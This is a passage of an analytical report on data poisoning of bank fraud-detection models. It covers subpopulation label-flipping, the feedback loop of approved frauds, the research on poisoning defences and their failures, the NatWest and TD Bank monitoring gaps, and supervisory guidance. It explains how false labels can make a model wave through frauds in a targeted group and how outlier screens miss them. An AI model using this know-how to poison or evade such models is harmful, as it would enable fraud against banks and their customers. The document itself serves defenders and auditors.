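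Victims' reports would reduce the poisoning even more than the theft. Suppose a thief sends one transfer a fortnight from each of 30 accounts for eight weeks, and the model approves all of them. If nobody reports anything, the training data gain 120 frauds labelled "legitimate". Now suppose that each fortnight, just before the bank retrains the model, half of the remaining victims notice and report every fraud on their account. The bank blocks those accounts and corrects the labels.

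The thief then completes about 56 transfers instead of 120. At the end, only about two accounts are still unreported, and they hold seven or eight frauds with false labels, a reduction of 94%. The bank has also gained almost 50 correctly labelled examples of the thief's methods, which should help the next model to catch him.

This example assumes that reports arrive before retraining. If they arrive a day after it, the false labels affect the model until the next version, so label delay matters as much as the number of reports. The poisoning is most plausible when the sums are small or customers rarely check their accounts, though the thief also earns less under those conditions.

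A second assumption is that the bank trains on every transfer its model approved. Carminati and colleagues describe two practices. In one, the bank retrains on recent transfers after making sure that they are not frauds. In the other, it retrains on whatever the model has classified as legitimate, so these frauds enter the training data unchecked.

Other conditions in the simulation also favour the attacker. He has a large set of real transfers from the same bank, which Paladini and colleagues admit is hard to obtain. The model is also the only control he faces, with no transfer limits or separate checks on recipients. Carminati and colleagues add that the attack is risky for the attacker. In their tests where he had no knowledge of the system, a random forest detected the attack in at least 68% of cases, and each detection could lead to prosecution.

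The simulation favours the bank in one respect, because it assumes that flagging a fraud immediately protects the victim. The six detectors flagged about 5% to 10% of all transfers, but Carminati and colleagues assume that a bank has enough staff to inspect about 1%. Such a bank could inspect only between one in ten and one in five alerts. Unless it automatically held the rest, some flagged frauds would go through, and the estimate that 53% to 91% of victims are protected would be too high. If the bank then stored uninspected transfers as legitimate, these frauds would also enter the training data with the wrong label.

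## A customer group as the target

An attacker can also target a wider group than the 30 account holders in the Milan simulation. In subpopulation poisoning, false training rows make a model fail on a naturally occurring group, such as customers of a certain age or payments to one type of shop. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues defined and tested this kind of attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). Jagielski had presented a first version at a 2019 workshop on AI in financial services, but the 2020 experiments did not use fraud data.

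Suppose a bank's training data contain 100 payments to garden centres in one region that share the usual signs of a stolen card, and 60 of them were frauds. A simple model that scores a payment by the share of frauds among similar past payments gives a new payment of this kind 0.60, and the bank reviews anything above 0.40. Someone with access to the fraud reports then records 25 of the 60 frauds as legitimate. New payments of this kind now score 0.35, so the bank approves them. Only the labels in those 25 rows are wrong. A thief who later uses a stolen card at one of these garden centres does not have to add anything to the payment to get it approved.

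The attack works because the false labels are concentrated, as in the earlier example of the 20 neighbourhoods. Scattered false labels can do much less damage. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports that flipping up to 20% of the labels across a set of handwritten digits lowered a random forest's accuracy by no more than 0.75 points.

### Damage inside and outside the group

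Jagielski and colleagues judge an attack by how much it raises the poisoned model's error rate compared with a clean model's. The rise inside the group is target damage, and the rise outside it is collateral damage. A successful attack uses few false rows to cause high target damage and little collateral damage. They measure both on new cases, so high target damage means that the model misclassifies new cases from the group and has not just memorised the false rows.

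Suppose 50 of the 10,000 frauds in the validation set used earlier took place at these garden centres. The clean model flags 40 of them and the altered model flags five, so recall in the group falls from 80% to 10%. Among the other 9,950 frauds, the altered model misses ten more than the clean one, which lowers recall by 0.1 percentage points. Overall recall is still 79.55% by the mixture formula.

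A bank should apply the definition to frauds alone, because genuine payments dilute a group's error rate just as they dilute overall accuracy.

### Census records, photographs and film reviews

The attacker in these experiments could not see the training data or the model's parameters, but had similar data from the same source. The attacker took rows from the target group, gave them the wrong label and added them to the training set. The team defined some groups by named fields, such as education, race and sex in census records, and others with an algorithm that clusters similar rows.

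The table shows average results for the five worst-hit clusters in each test, when the attacker added as many false rows as the group had genuine ones.

| Data and task | Model | Genuine rows in the group (approx.) | Accuracy lost inside the group | Accuracy lost outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records: income above $50,000 | Small neural network | 45 | 34 points | 1.4 points |
| Faces: gender | Large network, last layer trained | 48 | 13 points | 0.3 points |
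| Faces: gender | Same network, all layers trained | 38 | 39 points | 2.9 points |
| Film reviews: positive or negative | Language model, last layers trained | 171 | 3 points | None (gain of 0.3) |
| Film reviews: positive or negative | Same model, all layers trained | 136 | 13 points | 0.5 points |
| Small photographs: ten classes | Small network | 121 | 33 points | 1.4 points |
| Small photographs: ten classes | Large network, all layers trained | 181 | 62 points | 1.3 points |

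The census records are the closest to a bank's data. When the attacker doubled the number of false rows, accuracy in the worst-hit census cluster fell by 67 points. Groups defined by named fields lost less accuracy on average, but accuracy for Black women with a high-school education still fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. A bank that measures recall only by merchant type and region could miss the damage to a cluster spread across several of each.

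These figures are the worst of up to 100 groups, so they are a poor guide to a typical group. Some test groups were probably also tiny. One group in the face data fell from 100% to 60% accuracy regardless of the amount of poison, which would be consistent with two errors in five photographs.

The loss of accuracy outside the target group would also be far too large to hide in fraud data. In a test on 10 million payments, losing 1.4 points of accuracy means 140,000 extra errors, while the clean model in the earlier example made only 22,000. Part of the loss may be ordinary variation between training runs, since one of the film-review models improved slightly outside the group. Still, the experiments show that false rows can reduce accuracy for one group much more than for the rest, but they don't show that accuracy for the rest stays as steady as a fraud attack would require.

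### The impossibility result

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some models cannot be defended by algorithm alone. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The data fall into *k* separate groups, and the model knows which group each row belongs to.
2. The model gives every member of a group the same label, and that choice depends only on the labels of the group's own training rows. The paper calls such a model locally dependent.
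3. The model chooses the label that produces the fewest errors in training, which is the majority label.

Under these assumptions, for any training set of *n* rows, there is an attack that uses at most *n/k* false rows and leaves the model with less than a 50% chance of keeping its original decisions.

The proof uses the smallest group, which has at most *n/k* rows when *n* rows are divided into *k* groups. The attacker adds a copy of each row in that group with the opposite label. The group then has equal support for both labels, and no one can tell from the data which half is genuine, because the dataset would look exactly the same if the other half were genuine.

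If the groups differ in size, the attack can be much smaller. When the smallest group is a share *w* of the population, fewer than 2*wn* false rows are very likely to be enough. With 1,000 rows, five groups and a smallest group of 1%, that means 20 false rows instead of 200. The paper gives a probability of at least 99.3% for this example, while the standard form of the bound it uses gives 96.4%, but the difference does not affect the argument. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama et al., 2024) extends the result from the smallest group to any group. An attacker who can change existing labels has to flip just over half of the group's labels.

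Tests of existing defences show the same difficulty. One defence, TRIM, repeatedly removes the training rows that the model fits worst. In an artificial example with 20 genuine rows and 30 false ones, it removed genuine rows because they were outnumbered and the model fitted them worse. On the face data, it cut the damage to one group from 48 points to slightly below zero, but damage to another rose from 24 to 26 points. A different defence found every false row but also discarded a quarter of the training set, and it barely reduced the damage to the targeted group.

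How far the theorem applies to a fraud model depends mainly on local dependence. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) offers some evidence from attacks on single rows. In 690 cases, one false row changed the answer of TabICL, a model that reads labelled examples at decision time. In 643 of them, most of the 25 genuine rows nearest to the target in the model's internal representation had a label that was wrong for the target. TabICL's answers seem to follow the labels of neighbouring rows. But the false row often changed which rows were neighbours, so the theorem's fixed groups are a simplification even for a model that behaves locally. On one dataset, about one of the 25 nearest rows had the wrong label before the attack, and 22 did after a successful attack.

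### What a trusted set changes

The theorem covers only defences that work from the training data, without human input. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set could reveal an attack if the defender knows which groups to include. The proof assumes the defender cannot tell which of the conflicting labels are true, and verified labels provide that information.

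In the garden-centre example, the bank's data list 65 payments in the group as legitimate, but 25 of them are frauds. If the bank picks ten of the 65 at random and calls the cardholders, it has a 99.5% chance of reaching at least one who reports a fraud. If it instead draws 10,000 payments at random from all 10 million training rows, it has about a 2.5% chance of including any of the 25.

Fresh labels help for the same reason, as long as whoever altered the old labels cannot alter the new ones. Like any test data, they must also include enough frauds from the group. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Like Oil and Water* that the trusted set be balanced by group, but warn that collecting enough verified examples of rare groups may be difficult.

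### Why some groups are easier to affect

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) measured how many false rows it took to make a model misclassify half of a group. The model was a linear SVM, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The attacks targeted 2,736 groups in the census data and more than 12,000 in artificial data.

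The best predictor of how many poisoned rows an attack needed was how much worse a model has to fit the clean data as a whole to get the group wrong. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on the group predicted the number. If the boundary can move past the group without misclassifying many other people, the attacker has few genuine rows to outweigh, but if the group sits in the middle of similar people with the same label, the attacker has to outweigh their rows too.

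This position is hard to infer from a group's description. Rose and colleagues compared two similarly sized groups of women in clerical jobs, both of which the clean model classified perfectly. The attack on those recorded as "not in family" needed false rows equal to 7% of the training set, or about 1,100, while 2% was enough for those recorded as "unmarried". Groups were also generally easier to affect when the two classes were already hard to separate, which is discouraging for fraud detection because thieves try to look like customers.

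Tests on medical images support the same conclusion. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment that labelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, much as a bank might record fraud as legitimate. The more easily a model could tell the group from other patients, the more its accuracy fell for that group. Accuracy mostly recovered for groups that overlapped with others, because the model learned the correct rule from patients outside the group.

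Hiding group membership from the model might therefore help. In *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), flipping the cancer labels of one sex raised the gap in error rates between the sexes almost to its maximum of 1. When the researchers first removed information about sex from the inputs, the gap stayed at or below 0.046. A bank could hardly do the same with merchant type and region, since both help identify fraud.

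### Larger models

Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. (The paper once describes the census records as data on people with loans, but the task is to predict income.) They flipped labels inside a group instead of adding rows. When they flipped two-thirds of the group's labels, target damage was 89% higher for the largest model than for the smallest on the census data, 45% higher on the comments and 22% higher on the photographs.

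Model size made the most difference for medium-sized groups. On a group of 314 harmless comments that mentioned Buddhists, a very small language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82. On the largest groups, models of all sizes lost about the same amount of accuracy, and on the smallest groups, accuracy hardly changed.

That last result seems to contradict Rose and colleagues, who found that size did not matter, but the teams measured different things, so the results may be compatible. Flipping two-thirds of the labels means about 210 false labels in a group of 314 and 3,700 in a group of 5,541. If the number of false labels an attacker needs depends little on the group's size, as the SVM results suggest, flipping a fixed share will succeed more often in large groups.

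A fraud table probably resembles the census records more than the photographs, because the model can read merchant type and region directly as fields. Gupta and colleagues think the census groups suffered most because their data had such directly readable fields. However, none of these group studies tested boosted trees. The large minimum leaf size that may have protected the Debeka motor model might also make trees less locally dependent.

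A more recent test targeted a whole class rather than a subgroup. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports that changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the training data, made a model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. These figures are puzzling because trucks made up about 3% of the data. The false labels therefore covered only one truck in six, and losing almost the whole class should have lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points. Accuracy could have stayed level if the clean model already misclassified most trucks as something other than cars, but in that case the attack did little damage.

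### A failing group without an attacker

A model can perform poorly on many groups without being poisoned. Rose and colleagues selected 4,338 groups of low earners in the census data but set aside 1,602 of them (37%) because the clean model already misclassified at least half of each group's members. An auditor who treated every such group as evidence of an attack would have raised more than a thousand false alarms. The share at a bank could be very different, because the groups in this study overlapped and the model was simple.

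Chance alone produces some of these failures. If a model has an 80% chance of catching each fraud, regardless of group, it will still miss at least half the frauds in about 3% of groups with ten frauds each. A bank that checks 200 such groups should expect to find six or seven with results this bad.

Sparse training data can cause a real weakness. If the bank has seen only three frauds at these garden centres, the model cannot learn much about them and will score new ones as it scores payments to garden centres elsewhere. A change in fraud methods can have the same effect. If nine in ten frauds in the group now use a new method, and the model catches 10% of those but still catches 80% of the rest, recall in the group falls to 17% even though every training label is correct.

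Unreported fraud is even harder to tell from poisoning. A model learns exactly the same from 25 frauds that an insider relabelled as from 25 that cardholders never noticed. Two tests can narrow down the cause:

| Cause | Does an earlier model catch the group's recent frauds? | Does retraining on rechecked labels restore recall? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Probably not | Hardly, unless the check finds more frauds |
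| New method of fraud | No, though it catches the old kind | Only if the check finds frauds of the new kind |
| Unreported fraud | Yes, if its training data had better labels | Yes |
| Deliberate false labels | Yes, if it was trained before the change | Yes |

The earlier model doesn't help if the attacker's fraud is of a new kind that it never learned to flag. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack that teaches a model to accept an unfamiliar kind of case as part of a familiar class.

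Automatically retraining a model because it performs poorly on one group can make the problem worse. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested a method that helps rare groups by giving extra weight to training rows that a first model gets wrong. On photographs of birds, the method gave extra weight to 95% of the genuine rows in the rarest group, but also to 98% of the false rows in a subpopulation attack. The targeted group lost 31% of its accuracy, compared with 0.8% when the team kept the false rows out of the reweighting. Overall accuracy also fell, from 91% to 66%, so this attack would not have stayed hidden. Removing unusual rows instead of giving them extra weight discarded most of the rarest group along with the poison.

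If rechecked labels restore recall, that shows only that the old labels were wrong. To show that somebody falsified them, the bank needs evidence from outside the model. In the garden-centre example, the cardholders had reported the 25 frauds, so the bank's chargeback records should still contain them. A change log could also show who altered the labels and when. If the cardholders had never noticed the frauds, there would be no reports and no alterations to find.

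## Monitoring gaps found at banks, and what supervisors ask

A lack of publicly confirmed cases would be weak evidence that nobody has poisoned a bank's live fraud model. If the attack works, the bank approves the frauds and may never learn of them. If the bank notices that its model fails on some group of payments, it may blame a new method of fraud and retrain the model. Even a bank that can prove tampering may prefer not to disclose it.

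Similar accidental failures are better documented, because courts and regulators publish the details. At NatWest in Britain and TD Bank in the United States, monitoring systems ran for years while mishandling or leaving out whole categories of payment. Both systems were meant to detect money laundering, not fraud, but the cases show how long a gap can last in a working system and how people notice it.

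### NatWest: cash recorded as cheques

In December 2021 a London court fined NatWest for failing to properly monitor one customer, Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer in Bradford. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority brought the case and describes it in a press release, *NatWest fined £264.8 million for anti-money laundering failures*. When Fowler Oldfield opened its account in 2011, it expected sales of about £15 million a year, and its manager at NatWest wrote that the bank would not handle any cash for it. Over the next five years it deposited about £365 million, including £264 million in cash.

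The FCA's *Agreed Statement of Facts*, which NatWest accepted when it pleaded guilty, describes the bank's automated monitoring. Software from an outside supplier raised alerts in two ways. Targeted rules looked for specific activity, such as unusually large deposits. A broader check called the "Security Blanket" compared an account's activity with its past activity and with that of similar accounts. Investigators then decided whether to report an alert to the National Crime Agency.

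Many of NatWest's business customers sent their cash by courier to the bank's cash centres. A system that fed data to the monitoring software recorded these deposits as cheques. The error probably began when the bank introduced the software in 2008, and it lasted until March 2017. In November 2016, the bank estimated that the error affected £100 million a day.

Cheques carry a lower risk of money laundering than cash, so the software raised alerts on them only when activity was more unusual. Rules for cash did not apply to the cash deposits misrecorded as cheques. Rules for cheques could have caught some of them, but for most of the period NatWest had none that applied to this customer. About £151 million of Fowler Oldfield's cash was therefore covered only by the Security Blanket and a few unrelated rules.

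This resembles integrity poisoning in its effect, because the system went wrong on one category of payment and kept working on others. But the error came from a field that was wrong, and the software applied its rules to that field correctly. Nobody had changed the rules or taught the software anything false.

Fowler Oldfield was a small part of this large category. Its misrecorded cash totalled about £165 million over the whole relationship, less than two days' worth of the error at £100 million a day. Even on its busiest days, the company deposited no more than £1.8 million, under 2% of the daily total. A bank that tracked only the total value of courier deposits could easily have missed one customer's growth.

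### Staff notice the same error four times

NatWest staff came across the error several times before the bank repaired it.

| Date | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | An analyst investigating a staff report about Fowler Oldfield | A remark in the case notes, apparently not passed on |
| October 2015 | An analyst, perhaps the same one, investigating another staff report about the company | Another remark in the case notes, apparently not passed on |
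| April 2016 | A monitoring manager in a different division | An investigation of the data feed |
| July 2016 | Financial crime investigators reviewing Fowler Oldfield | A warning to the officer in charge of suspicion reports, but apparently not to the team that ran the software |

By November 2016 the bank had found a repair that cost about £8,500. Agreeing on who would pay for it and how to install it took a few more months.

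The first two discoveries began with people who handled the money. Staff at one cash centre had noticed a musty smell, which suggested long storage, and many Scottish banknotes, which were odd for a company based in Bradford. Staff made 11 internal reports about the company in all. An analyst who followed up such a report could clearly see that the software's record differed from what had arrived at the cash centre. The software could not detect the difference because it had no second source to compare with its record.

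The information that ended the relationship also came from outside the bank. In June 2016 the National Crime Agency told NatWest that police were investigating Fowler Oldfield. Until then, NatWest had not sent the agency any reports about the company itself.

### Checks that found nothing wrong

NatWest's quality reviewers checked the investigators' work on three of the 21 staff reports and automated alerts about Fowler Oldfield before the bank learned of the police investigation. They did not criticise the first and made minor corrections to the other two. A separate random sample also included the case, and its reviewers concluded that the investigators had decided correctly every time.

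These reviewers looked at how investigators had handled alerts, so a deposit that raised no alert could not enter their sample, however suspicious it was. Recall calculated from reported frauds has the same blind spot, because it leaves out frauds that no one reported.

A senior manager reviewed the case in 2017 and concluded that it was "not a systemic issue", because a search for other customers with repeated alerts had found nothing similar. But the search could have missed similar cases, since a customer whose cash looked like harmless cheques might never have raised an alert. NatWest later accepted in the agreed facts that the faults in its automated monitoring would have affected a significant number of customers.

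The same manager did ask for a change that would have helped. The managers responsible for investigations had been receiving figures on volume and productivity, and he wanted them to see trends by region, customer and relationship manager (the employee who looks after a business customer's account). In fraud-model terms, he wanted results by slice. Breaking down the alerts this way still would not have revealed the misrecorded cash, because the problem was missing alerts. To find it, the bank would also have had to compare the cash its centres counted with the cash its software recorded.

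In February 2013, another internal report found that since 2008 or 2009 the bank had had no process for reviewing the data that entered its monitoring software. A report in March 2015 found that nobody had reviewed or adjusted the Security Blanket since 2008, and that it probably wasn't working as intended. The 2015 report advised against a full adjustment, partly because it would be complex and partly because known problems with the data might spoil the result. So the bank knew that its data were generally unreliable well before it identified this error.

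### When closed alerts count against the next one

In November 2015 NatWest's investigators could deal with about 6,500 alerts a month, but the software was producing 9,000. Judged by these totals, the system would have seemed too sensitive. The bank responded in January 2016 by switching off 16 rules, choosing ones whose alerts had led to few or no reports to the National Crime Agency.

One of them was a rule for large cheque deposits. It had raised three alerts on Fowler Oldfield since September 2015, probably because the software mistook the company's cash for cheques. The alerts were a useful warning, but investigators closed them without making a report, so the bank did not count them as successes for the rule. Between January and September 2016 the company paid in another £131 million through the courier service.

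This measure can mislead when investigations are poor. Suppose a rule raises 100 alerts, 20 of them on real money laundering, but hurried investigators recognise only one. The rule's true precision is 20%, but its measured precision is 1%. A bank that switches off every rule below 5% would discard this one and lose 20 good warnings. It is unclear from the agreed facts whether NatWest considered that poor investigations, rather than poor rules, might explain the low number of reports. There was reason to consider it, because staff at the office that handled most of these alerts had complained that targets left too little time for difficult cases.

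The same danger is greater at a bank that trains a fraud model on investigators' verdicts. When investigators wrongly close alerts, the model learns to give similar payments lower scores. No one decides to lower those scores, so there is no decision that someone can see and reverse, as there is when a bank switches off a rule.

In *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*, the judge, Cockerill (2021), remarked in her list of failings in the investigations that closing the alerts made later ones less likely, because the algorithm in NatWest's software learned from experience. This is the part of the case closest to the loop in the Milan simulation, where approved frauds enter the bank's records as normal transfers.

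It is a single sentence, however, and she did not measure the effect. The Security Blanket, which nobody adjusted between 2008 and 2016, compared an account with its own history. It is therefore more likely that large deposits became part of Fowler Oldfield's normal pattern than that anyone retrained the software on false labels.

The dates are consistent with her remark but don't prove it. The Security Blanket raised four alerts on the company between August and November 2015 and none afterwards, although more than three-quarters of the courier deposits arrived in 2016. But the move to courier deposits could alone explain why the alerts stopped. The software gave those deposits the lower weight it used for cheques, whereas it had recognised much of the company's earlier cash as cash.

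### A customer's risk rating changes by itself

Fowler Oldfield's record contained a second wrong field. NatWest had rated the company high risk when it opened the account. In 2013 a project to describe customers' industries in more detail changed the company's entry from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores". Another project then recalculated customers' risk ratings, partly from these entries. In December 2013, a month after the company began depositing large amounts of cash, its rating dropped from high to low. The rating rose to medium the following April and did not return to high until March 2016.

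The wrong rating did little harm to the automated monitoring, which did not use risk ratings until spring 2016. It probably did more harm to reviews by staff. The bank's policy required a yearly review of high-risk customers, and a programme to repair their files may have skipped Fowler Oldfield because of the lower rating. But the bank had already missed the review due in November 2012, when the rating was still correct.

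NatWest thinks the change of industry may have caused the change of rating, but has not been able to confirm this, even though investigators had a named customer, an exact date and strong reason to find the answer. A bank that suspected tampering with a few dozen labels among ten million training rows would start with much less information. Without a log of who changed what, it might never be able to tell whether an insider had changed the labels or a data project had done so as a side effect.

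### TD Bank: 92% of activity left out

TD Bank knowingly created a much larger gap. In its charges against the bank, the Department of Justice (2024) said automated monitoring covered only about 8% of transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, leaving about $18.3 trillion of activity unmonitored. The monitoring left out most cheques and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages, bills and other routine transfers between American bank accounts.

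Finextra, a financial technology news site, reports that regulators and TD Bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring programme over a decade. No unusual test was needed to find the problem. According to the charges, the bank made no substantial update to the system from at least 2014 through 2022, even to close known gaps. TD Bank therefore mainly failed to act on what it knew, whereas NatWest's staff also failed for years to connect what they had seen.

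The case still shows why a bank should ask which payments a performance figure covers. Suppose 10,000 of a bank's 10 million payments are suspicious, and its system monitors 8% of all payments. If the suspicious payments are evenly spread, the system receives 800 of them. If it flags 640, its recall is 80% on the payments it monitors but 6.4% across all payments. Testing the system more thoroughly on the monitored payments would not correct the 80% figure, because the other 9,200 suspicious payments never reach the system.

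Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023, and the Department of Justice says the bank's failures enabled them. That is about one dollar for every $27,000 that went unmonitored, so it would not have been noticeable in the bank's total flows. The comparison is rough, since some of the $670 million may have passed through monitored channels. Five TD Bank employees helped one of the networks. This shows that criminals can recruit people inside a bank, although helping launderers is different from falsifying a model's training data.

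TD Bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties under its plea agreement with the department. Its monitoring gap also differs from a backdoor because it was so broad. An outsider who moved money by ordinary bank transfer would have benefited without knowing the gap existed.

### A legal duty for each customer

NatWest broke the Money Laundering Regulations 2007, which required a bank to check each business customer's transactions against what it knew about that customer. The bank also had to monitor more closely where the risk was higher, and be able to show the regulator that its monitoring was appropriate. Good average performance was therefore not enough. The overall design of NatWest's policies followed industry guidance, but the bank was still guilty because of how it had treated one company. Cockerill noted that nobody had suggested a deliberate breach, but these offences do not require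 one.

The regulations required a result but let the bank choose the method. The FCA acknowledges that the regulations did not explicitly require automated monitoring or any particular rule for cash. NatWest accepted that a bank of its size could not meet the duty without automation, since large banks may process billions of transactions a year.

Leaving the method open made it easier to put off repairs. In November 2013 staff at NatWest's corporate division asked for a temporary exemption from the bank's own policy, because the monitoring software could not treat high-risk customers differently. They expected an upgrade might take two to five years. Four months later the bank withdrew the request, arguing that neither its policy nor the law required the missing features. But other internal papers from 2014 said the gap did breach the regulations. The bank added the feature in March 2016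 and found that it didn't need an upgrade.

Later regulations replaced those of 2007, and both sets concern money laundering, so a fraud model that fails on one group of customers would not necessarily breach them. But they impose duties that apply to each individual customer, which are much harder to satisfy with an overall figure.

### What American guidance asks of a fraud model

American bank supervisors instead describe how a bank should manage its models. For 15 years their main text was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies withdrew in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces both that letter and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its handbook on the subject in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

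The guidance covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic (able to carry out tasks by itself), so it applies to a fraud model built from decision trees. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with complex models.

None of the guidance is binding, so it does not require banks to test either overall performance or performance by slice. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices.

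It does describe good practice. Developers may test a model on data kept out of training and on data from a later period, compare it with alternatives, and examine the quality of its data. Validators, who check the model separately, compare its output with actual outcomes and look for errors beyond limits the bank has set. The passages on testing, validation and monitoring do not mention performance on subgroups or the possibility that someone has deliberately altered the training data.

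Whether a bank detects an altered model depends heavily on how it sets its limits. In the earlier validation example, the altered model's recall fell from 80% to 79.6%. That model passes if the bank investigates only when overall recall falls by more than one point. If the bank also sets a limit for each type of merchant or payment, the model may fail, provided one of those groups contains enough frauds with the pattern. The bank could say it had followed the guidance in either case.

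Elsewhere in the text, the agencies recommend watching for changes in products, customers and the relevance of data, and a validator could treat any of these as a reason to look at one group separately. They also recommend assessing the combined risk when several models depend on the same data. NatWest's misrecorded cash was a fault of that kind, because one faulty feed weakened several controls at once.

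But the agencies' definition of a model leaves out fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. If a bank with NatWest's software applied this guidance, the Security Blanket would probably count as a model, while a simple rule for large cash deposits would not. A team that validated only the model might still find the faulty feed, but the guidance would not require anyone to check how the fault affected the rules. The agencies say a bank should decide for itself how to control tools outside the guidance. A decision like TD Bank's to leave certain payments out of monitoring could also go unvalidated, because it takes effect before any model produces a score.

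The section on suppliers is more relevant to backdoors. The agencies expect a bank to validate a supplier's product and monitor its results, even though the supplier may withhold its code, data or methods. They also say the bank should try to understand the data used to develop the product. If the supplier will not share that data, the bank can test only how the model behaves, and it has to guess which patterns to try.

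The guidance also says that reviewers should have the expertise to question a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. Whoever recognised cash among the cheques at NatWest in 2014 and 2015 had the necessary knowledge, but their remarks went no further than the case notes.

In April 2026 the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks manage their models, particularly how they use AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the new guidance leaves out.

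## Checking data and models before release

April 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies says that banks generally validate a model before using it. It allows exceptions, such as when the business need is urgent, and suggests that the bank then limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. A sudden wave of fraud could create such a need, because the bank would want to retrain its model within days, on recent data whose labels it has had the least time to check.

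Kühlem and colleagues conclude that keeping training data free of manipulation is probably an insurer's most effective defence.

### Where each row and label came from

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends keeping a permanent record of where training data came from and how they have changed. Staff can add entries to this record but cannot delete any, and whoever changes the data signs the change digitally. A hash, a short code computed from a file, shows whether the stored data still match the signed version. These measures are meant to prevent any one person from altering the data without leaving a trace.

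For a fraud model, the ledger should also give the reason for each label. A payment may be labelled "legitimate" because an investigator spoke to the customer, or only because nobody complained. The bank could list every payment that is labelled "legitimate" despite a fraud report. The list would include the 25 relabelled frauds in the garden-centre example, along with disputes that customers later withdrew. This check takes little work because it only compares two tables, and it covers every row.

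A signature proves who changed a label but not that the change was right, so a bank can also require a second person to approve label changes. Most changes turn "legitimate" into "fraud" when late reports arrive, while an attacker usually needs to turn "fraud" into "legitimate". If a bank makes 2,000 changes to "fraud" in a month and 100 to "legitimate", a second investigator can check all 100 properly, and 25 false changes would raise that 100 by a quarter. An approver who has to sign off all 2,100 will probably start approving them out of habit.

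Requiring approval for label changes does not catch a label that was false from the start. An investigator who wrongly closes a customer's report as "not fraud" enters a first label rather than changing an existing one, so the rule should also cover closed reports. It should also cover the software that joins reports to payments, because a data engineer who edits it can alter many labels without changing any by hand.

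The ledger would not expose some false rows, such as the approved frauds in the Milan simulation, because every entry about them would be true even though the label was wrong. For bought data, the agencies suggest asking suppliers to certify that the data contain no known compromised material, but this would not cover any that the supplier doesn't know about.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI also advise repeating the checks whenever new data or user feedback enter a model. At a bank, these inputs include each new batch of investigators' verdicts and each update to the examples that a tabular foundation model reads.

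### Duplicates and second opinions

Removing duplicates works against attacks that add identical rows, as in the motor-claims experiment. The check has to ignore identifiers such as policy or transaction numbers, or copies with different numbers will count as different rows. It does not catch rows that share a pattern but differ in other fields.

Duplicates can also be harmless. The health data that Kühlem and colleagues used shrank from 15,000 rows to 13,904 when they removed duplicates. A bank should therefore compare the number of duplicates with the number in earlier releases, and look at the largest groups of duplicates before deleting any. If it deletes them without looking, it may lose evidence of who added them.

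The bank can also have independent investigators relabel a random sample of rows. They should not see the old label or the model's score, because either could sway them. If a share *f* of the labels is false, the bank needs a sample of about 3/*f* rows for a 95% chance of drawing at least one false label. That means about 300 rows if 1% of labels are false and 3,000 if 0.1% are. At ten minutes a row, relabeling 3,000 rows takes 500 hours.

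One false label is weak evidence of poisoning, since some frauds always go unreported. The bank learns more by drawing separate samples from different slices of the data and comparing how often the labels are wrong. It can start with payments labelled "legitimate" that an earlier model flagged. Relabelling cannot expose altered rows whose labels are correct, such as those Pleiter and colleagues tested, but the bank can add the rows it verifies to a trusted set for later checks.

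### Screening for unusual rows

Outlier detection flags rows that differ from the rest of the table, without needing verified labels. Two common methods do this in different ways.

Isolation Forest picks a field at random, splits the rows at a random value of that field, and repeats until each row is alone. A row with an extreme value usually needs fewer splits than a row among many similar ones. The algorithm builds many trees from these random splits and flags the rows that needed the fewest splits on average. DBSCAN counts how many other rows lie within a set distance of each row. It joins crowded rows into clusters and flags any row that belongs to no cluster.

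*CatBack* reports how both methods performed on two of its poisoned datasets, in which 2% of the rows were false.

| Data | Method | Altered rows flagged | Clean rows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | Isolation Forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 (2%) |
| Census records | DBSCAN | 94 of 520 (18%) | 14,204 of 25,528 (56%) |
| Forest cover | Isolation Forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 (2%) |
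| Forest cover | DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 (23%) | 63,079 of 455,513 (14%) |

On the census data, both methods did worse than chance. Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows, none of them altered, while a random draw of that size would have included about ten altered rows. DBSCAN flagged clean rows three times as often as altered ones. Deleting every row it flagged would have removed more than half of the clean rows and raised the share of altered rows from 2% to 3.6%. On the forest data, DBSCAN did slightly better than chance, since about one in 31 flagged rows was altered, compared with one in 50 overall.

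Isolation Forest flagged exactly as many rows as the team had altered, so the team had apparently set that number in advance. A bank would not know how many rows had been altered. The attack also shifted all the altered rows in a similar way, which may have left them closer together than ordinary rows, and both methods treat tightly clustered rows as normal.

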